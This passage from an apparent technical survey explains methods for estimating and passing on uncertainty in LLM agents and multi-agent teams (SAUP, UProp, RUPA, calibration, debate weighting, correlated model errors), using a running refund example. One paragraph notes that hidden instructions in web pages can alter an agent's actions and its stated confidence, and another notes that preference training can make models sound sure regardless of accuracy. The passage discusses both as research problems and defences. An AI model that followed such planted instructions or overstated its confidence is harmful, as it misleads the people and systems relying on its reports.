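Lin and colleagues measured both effects. On short chains of linked questions, overconfidence dominated and the product was too high. They found dependence in only one of the four conditions there, and only barely. Dependence was much clearer in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which later actions build on earlier ones. The product of the steps' actual success rates was too low for both models they tested, at every length beyond a few steps. So the error can change direction between tasks, and a fixed correction to the product would not work for both.

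### Weighting steps by the agent's situation

One way to avoid the product is to compute a score that only has to rank runs, rather than a probability. *SAUP*, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), gives steps more weight when the agent seems to have gone off course. A 2025 version is titled *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*.

The method works on agents that think, act and observe in turn. For each step it computes an uncertainty Uᵢ from the average log-probability of the tokens in the thought and the action. It then measures two distances with a small language model trained on question answering. One is between the original question and the run so far, and the other is between the agent's action and the observation that came back. In the simple version, their sum is the weight Wᵢ. The score for a run of N steps is

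U(run) = √( (1/N) Σ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)² )

Squaring makes large values count for more than they would in an average. Suppose all three steps of a refund run have an uncertainty of 0.2, but the search returned a page about another product, so that step gets a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1. The score rises from 0.20 with equal weights to 0.38. The €480 page would probably not get a higher weight, because it was about the right product and looked relevant.

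The learned version replaces the simple weights with a hidden Markov model, which uses the sequence of distances to infer an unobserved condition, namely whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. People have to label example runs by hand to train the model.

Zhao and colleagues compared this version with measures applied only to the final step, using two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, the AUROC was 78% to 81%, compared with 60% to 71% for the best final-step measure. Most of that gain came from the learned weights, since the same formula with equal weights reached only 58% to 72%. However, learning the weights gave no advantage for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. The learned version scored 77.8%, a plain average over the steps scored 78.1%, and a version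 that gave later steps more weight scored 79.7%. Looking at all the steps seems useful, but labelling data by hand is not always worth the effort.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

SAUP treats each step's uncertainty as given and only changes its weight. But a step can look certain because an earlier choice has already settled its result. Suppose an agent picks up a price of €360 in half of all refund runs and €480 in the other half, and always calculates the refund correctly. Once it has a price, the refund is certain, so any uncertainty score computed on the calculation alone is zero. Across runs, though, the refund is €150 or €200 with equal probability, which is 0.69 nats of entropy.

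Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two parts. If yₜ is the decision at step t and x the task, then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x)

The first term on the right is intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are known. The mutual information is extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from those decisions. In the refund example, the calculation has no intrinsic uncertainty and 0.69 nats of extrinsic uncertainty.

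Computing the inherited part exactly would mean following every possible decision at every step, and the number of paths grows exponentially. UProp uses samples instead:

1. At each step, the model proposes ten decisions. The method picks one of them at random, carries it out and moves on to the next step.
2. It repeats this until the run ends, and records ten complete runs in this way.
3. It estimates the intrinsic uncertainty of each step from the probabilities of the ten proposals.
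4. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how far the proposals at earlier steps differ from the one it picked. If they all agree, that step should pass on no uncertainty.
5. It adds up both parts over the steps, corrects for the length of the run and averages over the runs.

The fourth step is a shortcut because the method never follows the proposals it did not pick. Duan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, assuming similar decisions lead to similar next steps. They measure similarity by comparing text, which could be unreliable for agents. Queries for the list price and the price paid may differ by a single word, but they lead to different refunds.

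Duan and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and earlier. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 77.1%, compared with 74.8% for the best single-step measure averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 62.8% and 59.3%. Leaving out the inherited part lowered UProp's AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points on the Linux tasks, so that part does carry information. Its share of the total grew over the run, and after the first few steps it was usually the larger part.

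These gains are small for the amount of computation required. A ten-step task takes about 1,000 proposed decisions and 100 executed actions. But the comparison is fair because the single-step measures used the same samples, and UProp still outperformed them in most settings with fewer samples.

### Following dependencies between distant steps

A decision late in a run may depend on something that happened much earlier and hardly at all on the step just before it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, therefore represent the run as a graph. Their method, RUPA, turns every message, action and observation into a node. It then compares texts and tool calls to link each new step to the earlier nodes it seems to depend on. The links represent different relations, such as repeating an earlier action, responding to an error message, continuing a line of reasoning or simply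 coming next.

Each node starts with its own uncertainty. For the agent's steps, this is the entropy of the model's predictions. For observations, it comes from visible signs of trouble, such as a failed call or an empty result. RUPA then takes a weighted average over the linked earlier nodes. A link's weight depends on its type and falls by 20% for each further step back. The base strength of a link is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for a response to an error and 0.35 for a plain succession. An additional factor reflects how much each type of link varies between runs.

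Say the refund agent is about to calculate the amount. The node just before has an uncertainty of 0.2, and the one before that is a failed query to the payment records, with an uncertainty of 1. If the extra factor is 1 for both links, their weights are 0.35 and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The inherited uncertainty is

(0.35 × 0.2 + 0.68 × 1) / (0.35 + 0.68) ≈ 0.73

A plain average would give 0.6. RUPA mixes this value with a fading average of all earlier scores and adds the uncertainty of the current step. It then passes the result to later steps, so an early failure can affect a distant step even though links reach back only five steps by default.

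Ma and colleagues tested six open models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants with tools. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for every model, but it led the next-best method by only 1.0 to 4.8 points. The choice of model mattered far more: RUPA's average ranged from 57.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 86.1% for Gemma 4 31B. For GPT-OSS-120B, RUPA scored exactly 50% on the command-line tasks and 57.7% on τ²-bench, where UProp scored 71.6%.

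When Ma and colleagues replaced the graph's links with random ones in a test on MiniMax-M2.7, the average AUROC fell from 71.8% to 68.1%, about the same as with no graph. So the gain came from which steps were linked. On GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA also ranked this model's runs better than the other methods did when given only the beginning of each run. This matters for an agent that sends payments, because a warning after the last step is too late.

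### Learning from finished runs

None of these scores is a probability. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, get one by learning from runs whose outcome is known. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, turns the token log-probabilities of a run into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, some how much it varies within a step, and some the state of the first and last steps. Others record simple facts such as the number of steps. A logistic model then computes

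C = σ(w · x + b)

where x holds the 48 numbers, w and b are fitted to the labelled runs, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A reduced version sets many of the weights to zero. Because the model is so simple, a few hundred runs are enough to train it, and on sets of 100 to 400 runs it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks.

The reduced version improved both ranking and calibration. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its AUROC was 70.6% and its ECE was 0.102. The best simple alternative for ranking, averaging token probabilities, had an AUROC of 64.9%. The best for calibration, which also rescaled those averages with one fitted parameter, had an ECE of 0.136. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the reduced version's ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.433 for the best alternative, but its AUROC was only 64.4%. The model had probably learned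 mostly that the agent rarely succeeds on this exam, which improves calibration without showing which answers to trust.

The weights also show that the most important warning sign most often came from the start or end of the run. On short factual questions, changes between steps and instability within individual steps also mattered.

A company would like to train such a model once and use it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works by training a model on one set of questions and applying it to another.

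| Trained on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if trained on the target | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 64.5% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the move left the ranking intact, but the probabilities were off by 50 points on average. A team that checked only AUROC would have missed this error. Training on seven datasets and testing on GAIA gave an ECE of 0.118, better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA itself. But the model trained on GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC, so the general model is better suited as a starting point than as a replacement for local data.

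A probability that is well calibrated for finished runs may not be calibrated halfway through, and researchers have begun to measure calibration error at checkpoints during the run. Conformal methods aim for one joint guarantee over several stages.

### Simple measures on agents that use tools

The methods above need token probabilities, and some also need training data. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well ordinary single-answer measures work when adapted to whole runs. They used five models, including Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, on four datasets in which an agent handles a request over several turns. Three were the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, and the fourth came from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. They generated one run per task without random sampling and used each measure to predict whether the run had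 succeeded.

The researchers compared three approaches. For token probabilities, they scored the action in each turn and combined the scores using rules such as the mean, the minimum, the first value or the last. For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its own last action and judged whether it had succeeded, either through P(True) or by stating a confidence. For agreement, the agent did each task three more times, and they scored how similar the runs were.

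Similarity between runs can be measured in several ways. One score checked whether the closing messages contradicted each other. Another compared the kinds of action in each run and divided the number of kinds found in both runs by the number found in at least one. If one refund run searches for the price, checks the payment records and pays, while another only searches and pays, they share two of three kinds of action and score 0.67. For a third score, a separate model read both transcripts and judged whether the runs reached the same outcome.

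The table shows the average AUROC over the combinations of model and dataset, taking the best variant in each combination.

| Approach | Extra work per task | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 62.8% |
| Self-assessment | One call | 69.1% |
| Agreement of closing messages | Three runs, plus text comparisons | 60.3% |
| Agreement of actions | Three runs | 70.5% |
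| Agreement of outcomes, as judged by a model | Three runs, plus three calls | 68.6% |

These averages overstate how well every approach would work in practice, because nobody knows the best variant in advance. The problem is worst for token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probabilities over the turns gave 72.5%, while using only the first turn gave 22.8%. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and dataset, 91 came out below 50%, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. A team that picked a rule on one dataset and used it on another could hold back its best runs.

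Self-assessment needs one extra call and did nearly as well as agreement between actions. P(True) reached 75% to 85% on BFCL-v4, but only 23% to 66% on the airline tasks. Agreement between outcomes also did poorly in one case, scoring 34.2% for GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks. The model succeeded on only 11% of these tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures, which can also agree with each other.

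Bouchard and Chauhan warn that their intervals are wide, typically about ten points either way, so small differences between scores mean little. They also tried two scores inspired by SAUP. The better one averaged 43.4% on the τ²-bench tasks, below the 53% from the sequence probability of the last turn alone. In tests by Ma and colleagues, SAUP scored between 51% and 83% on τ²-bench. Bouchard and Chauhan's result suggests that SAUP's gains on question answering may not carry over to tool use without further work. It doesn't refute SAUP, because the models differed and Bouchard and Chauhan had to adapt the method to runs without labelled situations.

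The agreement scores also have a practical limit, because the refund agent cannot pay the customer four times to see whether the payments match. The extra runs have to take place in a test copy of the system. It would take less computation to keep the conversation as it is and sample only the next action several times before carrying one out. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 58.8%.

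## How uncertainty is lost or passed on between agents

When one agent handles a refund from start to finish, any uncertainty it expresses early on remains in its context for later steps. In a team, the next agent often sees only what the previous one sent.

Suppose the refund chain now has an orchestrator that passes on the messages. The searcher writes, "The public price list gives €480 a year. I could not find what this customer paid, and some customers have discounts." The orchestrator shortens this to "Price: €480. Unused months: 5. Calculate the refund." The analyst works out €200 and reports a confidence of 0.99, which is reasonable for such an easy sum. The reviewer gets an amount, a correct calculation and a high confidence, but no warning that the customer's actual payment is unknown.

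If customers in such cases paid the list price 60% of the time, the refund is right only about 59% of the time (0.60 × 0.99).

### Why the receiver's score misses the doubt

Let m be the message that the analyst receives. The chance that the refund is right is

P(right) = P(m true) · P(right | m true) + P(m false) · P(right | m false)

A score computed on the analyst's output can at best estimate how likely the answer is to be right if the message is true. It cannot estimate P(m true), the probability that the message is true.

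Even if the message kept the hedge about the price, the analyst could still answer €200 every time, so its score would change only if its task included judging the price.

*Lost in Communication* tests how well uncertainty passes from a subagent that produces a reply to an orchestrator that relays it. The study applies four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that cover facts stored in the model, estimates of magnitude, and tool use. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the experiment fixed the relayed content, so careless summaries cannot be the whole explanation. The study's term for this weakening of the signal is "vanishing uncertainty".

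We can't tell from a weak correlation how many wrong answers got through. But a company that monitored only the orchestrator would have learned little about which replies the subagent was unsure of.

### What the message leaves out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace part of the problem to the form of the messages. An agent choosing among three search queries might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Either way it sends the first query, and the search tool receives the same text. Yet the entropy of the choice is 0.23 nats in the first case and 1.10 in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options.

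They use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain choice arrives as a complete query or a filled field, and the receiver relies on it more than it should. The analyst may still notice that €480 looks high for this customer, but that would be a new estimate based on the message. It would not recover the searcher's information about the missing record.

Shi and colleagues compared four kinds of message in an experiment with Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that searched the web to answer HotpotQA questions. They sampled 20 answers per question and used the semantic entropy of those answers to label the question as high or low in uncertainty. A second component then tried to predict this label from the answer alone, or from the answer with a confidence score, a written description of the doubt, or a signal from the first model's internal activations. Its predictions were best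 with the activation signal, by both AUROC and accuracy.

This is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it may seem, because the labels come from a threshold on semantic entropy. If the sender had passed on the entropy itself, the receiver could have predicted every label correctly. The experiment shows that the activations contained more information than the particular score it used. It also tested whether the receiver could recover the sender's uncertainty, not whether the receiver could tell if the answer was right. In a separate comparison across several models, Shi and colleagues found that adding an uncertainty signal consistently reduced the receiver's overconfidence.

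Passing activations also requires access to the sender's internals and a receiver that can use them. Words and numbers are the practical choice for closed models and for teams that mix models.

### Saying what a number is about

An agent can receive a confidence score intact and still misread what it measures. The searcher may report 0.95 because it is sure it copied the page correctly, and the analyst may take this as a 95% chance that the customer paid €480. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an uncertainty statement as a number together with what it is about, which decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. In the refund example, the searcher could send the analyst and the reviewer "0.60 probability that this customer paid €480" as a reason to check the payment records.

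A score's intended use matters because one that ranks refunds well enough to choose which to audit may still be unsuitable for a fixed payment threshold. Xia and colleagues point out that later oversight cannot recover the searcher's doubt if it never reaches the rest of the system. For example, an auditor who finds only "€200, confidence 0.99" in the log has no reason to check the price.

The receiver also needs the evidence. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has subagents send the orchestrator their state (progress, uncertainty and whatever is blocking the work), a request for an adjustment, and the supporting observations from their tools. Removing any one of the three lowered success on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks, and removing the observations lowered it most. The results average only two runs per version, and the test removed the whole state report at once, so it doesn't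 isolate the effect of the uncertainty. Still, the result makes sense for the refund, where a link to the price list would let the reviewer see what kind of page the figure came from, which a bare 0.60 would not.

The analyst could pass on two numbers, 0.60 for the price and 0.99 for the sum if the price is right. Multiplying them is valid, as it is for the conditional rates in a single run, and gives the 59% from above.

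*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) computes uncertainty along the whole path of messages, using a graph of outputs much like the one in UMAS. It assigns each node a probability of error that includes inherited errors. In the refund example, that probability would be about 41% for the analyst's output, although the calculation itself fails only 1% of the time. The method needs no training and only one run, so a system can use it while the team is still working.

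### Giving confident agents more influence

In a debate, each agent reads several answers and has to decide which to trust. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) measured each agent's uncertainty after every round and passed it to the others in one of two ways.

The simpler method puts a confidence score from 1 to 10 next to each answer in the prompt. It takes the inverse of each agent's uncertainty, rescales the inverses to average about 5, and rounds them. Three agents with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 would get scores of 9, 4 and 2.

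The other way changes the receiving model's attention. When a model writes a token, attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences it. If token i belongs to an answer from agent j with uncertainty uⱼ, DebUnc changes its weight wᵢ to

wᵢ′ = k · wᵢ / uⱼ

where k keeps the total weight on the agents' answers unchanged. Suppose the three answers above each had 20% of the attention, with the remaining 40% on the rest of the text. Their shares become 37.5%, 15% and 7.5%. One version rescales only the other agents' answers, and another includes the receiver's own previous answer.

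Yoffe and colleagues had three copies of one model debate for three rounds, followed by a majority vote. Their main measure of uncertainty was the average entropy of the token distributions. They also simulated a perfect measure, which gave high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Without any confidence signal, the debates reached 53% with Mistral 7B and 63% with Llama 3 8B.

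| How confidence reached the agents | Mistral 7B, token entropy | Mistral 7B, perfect measure | Llama 3 8B, token entropy | Llama 3 8B, perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 54% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Attention, other agents' answers | 54% | 64% | 63% | 73% |
| Attention, all answers | 55% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

With the real measure, the gains were at most two points, about the size of the margins of error. Its AUROC averaged only 62.7%, so the agents often received bad advice about whom to trust. How the agents receive the number also matters. The perfect measure, which cannot exist in practice because it needs the right answers, raised accuracy by only four points, even though it always identified those answers. The models seem to have made poor use of the number in the prompt. Both are small and old, and newer ones may use such numbers better.

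DebUnc would not help the hand-off from the searcher to the analyst, because both of its ways of passing on confidence compare senders with one another, and here there is only one. The searcher's confidence would always be 5, and rescaling would return the attention weights to their original values. The attention method also needs a model whose code the user can change. Yoffe and colleagues add that the order of the answers matters, since a later answer can carry over information from an earlier one that the method is meant to play down.

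ReConcile, a 2023 method by Chen, Saha and Bansal, uses confidence in the final vote. As Lin and colleagues describe it, agents state their confidence cⱼ along with their vote vⱼ, and a function w converts it into a weight. The group's answer is the y with the largest total

Σ w(cⱼ) · 1[vⱼ = y]

where 1[vⱼ = y] is 1 if agent j voted for y and 0 otherwise. Say two agents vote for €200 with a confidence of 0.70 each, and a third votes for €150 with 0.95. If w turns 0.70 into 0.3 and 0.95 into 0.8, then €150 wins by 0.8 to 0.6 against the majority. The conversion is needed because models use confidence numbers differently. ReConcile also shows the reasoning of confident agents to those who disagree, so a badly calibrated agent can affect the discussion as well as the vote.

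Later methods address the same two weaknesses, the scale of the confidence scores and the choice of messages. Armstrong's MARGIN (2026) puts different agents' confidence on a common scale before combining it. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds a score for each answer to the agents' prompts, based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and considers diversity when selecting which messages to keep. UMAS includes credibility weights in a score for the whole team.

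### An orchestrator that keeps its own estimate

Probabilities from separate agents can be inconsistent with one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example from the 2026 race for governor of New York. Three models each assigned a probability to a different one of three mutually exclusive outcomes. The probabilities were 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which add up to 1.33, although the total for mutually exclusive outcomes can't exceed 1. In another case, about international health emergencies declared in 2026, the probabilities added up to only 0.71.

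Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, propose keeping one coherent distribution in the orchestrator. The agents can remain black boxes that send ordinary messages. The orchestrator holds a belief r about something that matters for the task, such as whether the payment is right, and updates it after each message z:

rₜ(y) ∝ rₜ₋₁(y) · [q(y | zₜ) / p₀(y)]^α

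Here y is a possible outcome, p₀ is the belief before any messages, and q(y | z) is the probability of y after a message like z, estimated from past tasks. The exponent α sets how strongly the orchestrator relies on the agent that sent the message. The symbol ∝ means that the orchestrator rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose nine payments in ten are right, so the belief starts at 0.90. The searcher reports a price from the public list, and payments based on that list have been right 60% of the time. With α = 1, the belief falls to 0.60. The reviewer then approves the payment. Past approvals were right 95% of the time, so the belief rises again:

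0.60 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.633 for "right"

0.40 × (0.05 / 0.10) = 0.200 for "wrong"

After rescaling, the belief is 0.76. The approval helps, but it doesn't erase the doubt about the price.

The update assumes that the messages are independent once the outcome is known. If three copies of the reviewer approve and the orchestrator counts each approval in full, the belief rises to 0.93, even though the second and third copies may have added no new information. With α = 1/3 for each, the three approvals count as one and the belief stays at 0.76. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend this kind of discount when agents share a model or data, but how to estimate its size is still an open research problem.

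They present their examples as starting points, not complete algorithms. They also concede that evidence is limited that ordinary prompt-based orchestration performs worse because it lacks an explicit probability model. They base their argument on long, high-stakes tasks, where fixed rules about whom to ask and when to stop are hard to write.

The estimate is also only as accurate as the record q is based on, which could easily be biased for refunds. A customer who gets €50 too little will probably complain, but one who gets €50 too much may not, so the orchestrator would underestimate the risk of payments based on the public price list. The company would have to audit a random sample of payments to avoid this.

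### Confidence in shared memory

A hand-off can also take place over weeks, because many agents write notes to a memory that they or other agents read later. If the searcher stores "Yearly subscription: €480" without recording its uncertainty, an agent that handles next month's refund will find what looks like an established fact. Lin and colleagues warn that agents can mistake a low-confidence guess for a fact unless the system stores the confidence with the entry. An entry can also go out of date while it remains relevant, for example if the list price rises after the searcher saves it.

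When agents share a memory, their errors become correlated. Suppose 100 refunds each need the same price, and a lookup is wrong 10% of the time. With independent lookups, about ten refunds will be wrong. If all 100 use one stored entry, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that none is wrong and a 10% chance that all are. If all are wrong, comparing them with one another won't reveal the error, because they all use the same price.

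Lin and colleagues' survey includes two 2026 methods that deal with parts of this problem. Meng and colleagues calibrate shared memory before agents use it as evidence, and Essam and colleagues attach confidence to the entries of a shared knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Methods for deciding when to save or delete an uncertain entry are still rare.

Hu and colleagues propose provenance records, which track where information came from and how it moved through the team. A record for the price would contain the page, the date and the searcher's note about discounts. The next agent could then check the price again instead of relying on an old confidence number. That number applied to one customer, and the next customer may have paid a different price.

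### When stated confidence misleads

These methods all assume that more confident answers tend to be better. Training can weaken that link. Developers tune many assistants on people's preferences between answers, and Lin and colleagues note that this can reduce calibration. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, a model can learn to sound sure regardless of how likely it is to be right. Rewarding low uncertainty directly carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to report less uncertainty without resolving its cause.

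Agents are sometimes more confident in the runs that fail than in those that succeed. When Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B forecast its own success during runs in the simulated household ALFWorld, the forecasts had an AUROC of 29.3%, where chance is 50%. A system that gave more influence to the confident runs would usually have favored failures over successes. A simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far reached 76.8%.

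Ordinary recalibration did not fix this. It could stretch or flatten the scores but not reverse their order, so it gave nearly every run the same forecast. The forecasts became almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling runs apart, with an AUROC of 49.8%. Reversing the scores would have worked for this model, but not for every model. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on the same task had an AUROC of 53.3%, so reversing them would have made them worse. A team therefore has to test each agent's confidence on its own tasks before letting it influence other agents.

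One remedy is to reward a model during training when its hedged text leads readers to good decisions, as Band and colleagues (2024) do in work that Lin and colleagues discuss. In a team, the reader could be the next agent. Training would then reward the searcher for mentioning the missing payment record if this led the analyst to ask for it.

An attacker can also corrupt an agent's confidence. Hidden instructions in a web page or document can change both what the agent does and how sure it claims to be. Repeated sampling may not reveal the attack, because the same text can influence every sample and make them agree. Lin and colleagues suggest scores based on internal activations, which don't depend on what the agent writes about its confidence. They also call for benchmarks that measure how much each kind of score degrades under attack, so it would be premature to assume that activation-based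 scores are safe from it.

Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring messages continuously and examining them more closely when the risk is high or trust in the source is low. They argue that filtering a system's inputs is not enough, because bad information can enter and spread while the team is running.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest basing trust in an agent on its record, with weights proportional to exp(−βL). Here L is the sum of −ln p over past tasks, p is the probability that the agent's messages implied for what actually happened, and β sets how quickly trust falls as L grows. Suppose two agents are each right on six of ten tasks. The first always implies a 0.60 probability that it is right, and the second always implies 0.99. Their losses L are about 6.7 and 18.5, so with β = 0.1 the first agent gets roughly three times the weight of the second.

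Weighting agents by their past records helps correct for habitual overconfidence, but it reacts slowly to a sudden change. If an attacker takes over an agent with a long good record, the agent keeps most of its weight at first. Before an irreversible payment, the reviewing agent would need to compare the price reported by the searching agent with a source that the searching agent cannot alter, such as the company's own payment records.

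## Why agreement among agents can mislead

The orchestrator in the previous section had to avoid counting three approvals from copies of one reviewer as three separate pieces of evidence. The same problem arises whenever a system treats agreement as confirmation, whether it takes a majority vote or lets agents debate until they agree. The more likely the agents were to make the same mistake, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

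### What a vote is worth

Suppose five agents have to decide whether the refund policy covers a set-up fee, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. Lin and colleagues give a formula for votes whose errors are independent. If vⱼ is the vote of agent j, then

ln [P(yes | votes) / P(no | votes)] = ln [P(yes) / P(no)] + Σ ln [P(vⱼ | yes) / P(vⱼ | no)]

The first term on the right is zero because the prior odds are even. If each agent is right 70% of the time, every yes vote adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Five yes votes add up to 4.24, which gives odds of about 69 to 1 and a probability of 98.6%. But if the five agents are perfect copies of one another, the last four votes add nothing, and the probability is only 70%.

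Opposing votes cancel, so if independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a 4–1 split gives the majority answer the same probability of being correct as three unanimous votes (92.7%), and a 3–2 split gives it the same probability as a single vote (70%). Counting votes this way works only if the agents are equally reliable. If an agent that is right 90% of the time votes no, and two that are right 60% of the time vote yes, the probability that no is correct is 80%.

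Most teams fall somewhere between independence and perfect copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrows a formula from survey statistics to say where:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of agents, φ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents, and n_eff is the effective number of independent votes. With five agents and φ = 0.2, n_eff is 2.8. Adding more agents with the same correlation cannot raise n_eff above 1/φ, which is 5 here.

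Putting this number into the log-odds formula can give a badly wrong result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that it summarizes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose the five agents share a source that makes them all give the same answer, right or wrong, on one question in five, and they vote independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.2, and using 2.8 votes in the log-odds formula would give 91%, but a unanimous vote is actually right only 82% of the time. Questions on which the agents use the shared source always produce unanimous votes, so they account for 59% of the unanimous votes although they are only a fifth of all questions.

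Agents' errors can depend on one another because the agents run on the same model or on models with similar training data, or because they influence one another by exchanging messages during the task.

### How similar the errors of different models are

Even models from different companies make errors that are less independent than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

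Kohli had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

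The "right" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity explains only a little of the result, because the effective number was still just 2.7 on sentences where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies.

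Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues had several panels choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for models that judge other models' answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
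| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from three companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Wrong labels in the test could explain some of the overlap, since every judge that answered correctly on a mislabeled pair would be marked wrong.

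A large panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that were right. Without an answer key, a team would not know which model to trust instead.

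The highest figure comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This comparison probably overstates how alike the models are. Forecasters who all give an event a 60% chance have the same error, even if they reached that number in different ways, and the figures for people come from a different set of questions.

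### What communication adds

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, tried to separate the effect of shared models from the effect of messages between agents. They built 20 agents by combining four small open models with five prompt styles, and ran them on five sets of questions. They used five arrangements: one in which the agents worked independently, and four that differed in who could read whose answers. One of those four, a tree, used only 15 of the agents.

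Even when two agents had different models and prompts and worked independently, their correlation was 0.35. Sharing a model raised the correlation by about 0.10, although whether a pair shared a model explained almost none of the variation between pairs. Sharing a style of prompt raised it by 0.01. The table shows what each arrangement added. Its last two columns compare each agent's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the answers it gave when working alone.

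| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Added correlation | Right alone, wrong in the group | Wrong alone, right in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads all earlier answers | 0.18 | 31.7% | 9.5% |
| Debate | Each agent reads all first answers, then revises | 0.12 | 25.6% | 11.1% |
| Tree | Each agent above the bottom layer reads two answers | 0.07 | 30.5% | 7.5% |
| Hub | One agent reads all the others | 0.01 | 23.1% | 6.0% |

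The last two columns make the results look worse than they are because they include random variation between two runs of the same agents. That variation must account for nearly all of the hub arrangement's 23.1%, since only one agent there reads anything from the others. Compared with the hub, the chain turned about 9% more of the right answers into wrong ones, and debate only 2 or 3% more.

Average accuracy on these questions barely changed in the chain, but the share of agents behind the leading answer now often overstated how likely that answer was to be right. This false consensus arose because many of the votes repeated earlier ones. In other cases the vote share was too low. If four of ten agents answer €150 and the other six give six different amounts, the leading answer has only 40% of the votes but may well be right. Huang and colleagues found this pattern among independent agents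 on arithmetic questions.

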